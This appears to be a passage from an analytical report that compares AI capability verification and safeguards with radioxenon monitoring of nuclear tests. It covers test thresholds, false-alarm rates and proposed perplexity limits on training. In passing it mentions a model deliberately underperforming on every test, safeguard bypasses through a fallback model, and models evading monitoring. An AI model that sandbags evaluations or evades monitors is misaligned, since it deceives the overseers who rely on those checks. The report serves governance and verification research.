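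Safeguards also block some legitimate requests and miss some harmful ones. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. This helps researchers if the earlier blocks were errors, but not if harmful requests now get through. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust as before, but evaluators cannot confirm this without knowing how many harmful requests the classifiers miss. Another model still answers blocked requests, and paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of version 5.1 ran on this fallback model.

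Capability scores are therefore most useful for deciding how strong the safeguards need to be, and on their own are a poor basis for deciding whether a release is acceptable. A rule based on use is much harder to enforce. An outside evaluator can measure ability with access to the model alone, but checking how people use it would also require the list of approved organizations, the record of failed safeguards and some access to customers' requests. Anthropic keeps data from Fable for 30 days by default to monitor safety, but those records contain its customers' private work.

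## Sorting AI test results by the radioxenon method

If states agreed to ban certain AI models and set up an inspectorate to find them, the inspectorate would, like the IDC, have to sort many suspicious readings, most of them from permitted sources. No such inspectorate exists. The table pairs each step of xenon monitoring with its nearest equivalent in AI testing. The pairings are inferences from how the two fields work, not an established method.

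| Xenon monitoring | AI testing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Count above the decision threshold | Score above test noise | In use |
| Concentration unusual for the station | Score unusual for comparable models | In use, without an agreed rule |
| Isotope ratios | Profile across several tests | Scores exist, but no agreed way to interpret the profile |
| Tracing xenon to a known plant | Records of training and access | Some voluntary access; compulsory checks only proposed |
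| Chimney data | Developers' own reports | Voluntary; outside checks planned |
| Trapping the xenon | Removing the unwanted ability | Safeguards in use; removal still a research topic |

### Scores above the noise

A xenon detector records some counts when no xenon is present, and a model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. With four options per question, guessing gives 25 correct answers out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3. At the IDC's false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold would be

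25 + 1.645 × 4.3 = 32.1

A model would therefore need 33 correct answers to show any knowledge. Longer tests can detect smaller differences. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2, an early language model, scored 32.4 per cent on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. That score would have missed the threshold on a 100-question test, but MMLU has more than 10,000 questions, so GPT-2 was doing better than chance.

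Tests also stop being informative as scores approach the maximum. About 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 per cent in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. Harder tests have replaced it, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

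The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and publishes an uncertainty range for each model's score. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a rival with a score of 156 would not be clearly better.

### Unusual for comparable models

The IDC compares each station with its own past, but an inspectorate would have to compare a model with other models, and first decide which ones are comparable. It could group them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but outsiders often have to guess it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some of the most capable, took fewer than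 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates had been much higher, so an inspectorate relying on them would have put these models in the wrong group.

Release dates are easier to establish. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its leading models' scores on its own version of the ECI, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above it, within the usual variation. In the IDC's terms, Mythos Preview might be Level C and Opus 4.7 Level B. As with xenon, the higher level would be a reason to look more closely but would not be evidence of a violation.

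### A profile across several tests

Isotope ratios are useful because dilution does not change them. An inspectorate could look for something similar in AI test results by removing the effect of a model's general ability and examining what is left.

The ECI already separates general ability from the difficulty of each test, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In a common version, a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability

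1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit better succeeds 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on a virology test when its general ability predicts a score of 73. The gap suggests that its developer trained it specially for biology. It does not show why, because a vaccine company's model could have the same profile as one built for a weapons programme.

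A very capable general model could have dangerous skills and an ordinary profile. The profile can help identify specialized training, but an ordinary profile is not evidence that a model is harmless.

### Records and developers' reports

For an AI model, the equivalent of tracing xenon to a known plant is examining how the developer trained the model and who has access to it.

Outsiders have begun to see such records. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined internal evidence at Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help competitors. METR could still say what kinds of evidence were missing. It also found that much of the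 removed material had several plausible interpretations, so even full access would not have settled every question.

An AI inspectorate could keep training records confidential, as the STAX project does with chimney data from isotope plants, although a leak could do much more harm to an AI developer than to a plant operator.

Compulsory checks have been proposed but not put in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of operations used in training. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were being used. The agreement would also ban some kinds of research, but this ban would be harder to verify because research needs fewer chips than a large training run.

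Developers' own reports are the closest match to chimney data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. STAX has its own detectors in the chimneys, whereas Anthropic calculates these figures itself. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its own risk teams have, so that they can verify the figures.

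### Removing the unwanted ability

A charcoal trap can hold back xenon without affecting the molybdenum that hospitals need, because xenon is a waste product. A dual-use AI ability is useful, so a developer who removed it would take it away from defenders such as Mozilla as well as from attackers.

Safeguards like those on Claude Fable leave the ability in the model. A developer can go further by excluding dangerous material from the training data, or by training the knowledge out of a finished model. Both methods seem more promising for narrow knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, than for a broad skill such as programming. Inspectors would also have to check that a little extra training could not restore what the developer removed.

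### One prohibited model in 200

Prohibited models would probably be rare, as nuclear tests are. In an invented example, an inspectorate tests 200 models, one of which is prohibited. Its first test flags 95 per cent of prohibited models and 4 per cent of permitted ones. The inspectorate then gives the flagged models a second test, which flags 90 per cent of prohibited models and 10 per cent of permitted ones.

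| | Prohibited models (expected number) | Permitted models (expected number) | Chance that a model in this group is prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the first test | 0.95 | 7.96 | 11% |
| Flagged by both tests | 0.855 | 0.796 | 52% |

When the first test flags a model, the chance that the model is prohibited rises from 0.5 to 11 per cent, so about eight of the nine flagged models are permitted. A model flagged by both tests has about an even chance of being prohibited, and an inspectorate that punished every such model would be wrong nearly half the time.

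Requiring both tests to flag a model also raises the chance of missing a prohibited one, from 5 per cent with the first test alone to 14.5 per cent. If the inspectorate instead gave both tests to every model and investigated those flagged by either, it would miss only 0.5 per cent of prohibited models but flag about 27 permitted ones.

The 52 per cent figure assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a permitted model flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other permitted model to be flagged by the second. AI tests are seldom independent. According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index can estimate a model's overall score from any subset of its tests. This works because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A permitted model that triggers a false alarm in biology because it is generally capable will probably trigger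 one in chemistry too.

Suppose the second test wrongly flags half of the permitted models that the first one flagged, instead of a tenth. About four of them remain, and the chance that a model flagged by both tests is prohibited is only

0.855 / (0.855 + 3.98) = 18 per cent

Tests can share other weaknesses, such as answers that have leaked into the training data. A model that deliberately underperforms could also lower its scores on every test.

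A different kind of evidence would probably help more than another AI test. Xenon analysts gain a lot from a seismic signal because isotope plants do not produce one. Training records could provide similar evidence for AI, but they are not fully independent of test scores, since a powerful permitted model may also have needed a lot of computing power.

The inspectorate would also have trouble measuring its error rates. Xenon researchers can test their methods by adding simulated explosions to real station data. But someone would have to build prohibited AI models to find out whether a test detects 95 per cent of them, and the agreement might forbid that.

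### Retraining and rapid progress

Radioxenon decays at a fixed rate, so analysts can calculate what a sample would have contained a week earlier. An AI model's abilities change only when someone changes the model, rather than at a fixed rate. A developer can retrain it the day after an inspection and make the result out of date.

An inspectorate could store a digital fingerprint of the tested weights. If the model in use no longer matched that fingerprint, inspectors would know that the developer had changed the model, but they would have to retest it to learn what the change had done.

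Rapid progress causes a different problem. Suppose an inspectorate applied the IDC's formula for unusual concentrations, median + 3(*Q*3 − *Q*1), to the past year's scores of leading models. If scores had risen steadily by *g* points over the year and the newest model scored *s*, the median would be *s* − *g*/2 and the spread of the middle half would be *g*/2. The threshold would be

(*s* − *g*/2) + 3(*g*/2) = *s* + *g*

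A new model would count as unusual only if it were a full year of progress ahead of the newest model on the trend line. Anthropic's trend is 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points would have counted as usual.

Faster progress would raise the threshold further. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI scores sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. After a year at the new pace, the formula would count that pace as normal and flag a model only if its score jumped nearly twice as far.

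### A limit based on predicting text

A fixed limit would not drift in this way. OpenAI proposed one in November 2026, based on how well a model predicts text.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as mathematics and programming, and the training rewards successful attempts. The proposed measure covers only pretraining. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, its loss for that token is −ln *p*. Its pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean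 better prediction.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures and argued that developers should use loss to set shared safety standards. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

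Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

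Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with losses reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* and scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

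| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. An inspectorate that measured only loss would have missed most of the progress between them.

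Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough idea of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models from other companies, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best public models overall. If the same holds elsewhere, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

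Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by changing their training in ways that worsened the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or train the model further to see whether hidden abilities appear.

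Loss figures can also differ without any cheating. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Only the second has reached Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70. An inspectorate could solve this problem more easily than gaming by using the same texts for every model and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

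The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and, according to 凤凰网科技, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, because even an incomplete slowdown would buy time and developers could improve the rule later. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If someone broke or relaxed the limit, progress could catch up very quickly.

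Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's abilities once all its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) also argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and AI's share of research deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Relying on loss alone resembles judging a sample by Xe-133 alone, though this comparison is also an inference.

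### Nuclear verification as a precedent

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how states check three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. States would need secure and affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing private data, and an initial, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly once governments agreed to it.

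The IMS can serve as an example of such a system, although the link to Baker's proposal is an inference. The CTBTO has built the network and its methods without a treaty in force. But the incomplete stage can last a long time, since on-site inspections are still impossible after 30 years.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, whereas AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The history of xenon monitoring suggests that the contrast between nuclear and AI checks is real but easy to overstate, because experts can agree on how much Xe-133 a sample contains and still disagree about its source.

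*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no outside authority can force states to keep an arms control agreement, so they rely on each other's restraint. Such restraint is harder to maintain when many actors have access to the technology and one violation gives the others a reason to break the agreement too. Both works criticize parts of the comparison without rejecting arms control for AI. The 2020 report considers bans on specific military uses possible if states can agree on terms and ways to verify them.

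Baker's optimism and the 2026 objection are easier to reconcile than they seem, because they concern different things. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, much as they can count missiles, but they have no equally objective way to measure what a model might do. Checks on chips are also a poor substitute for measuring ability when training methods improve quickly. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would not have stopped most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.
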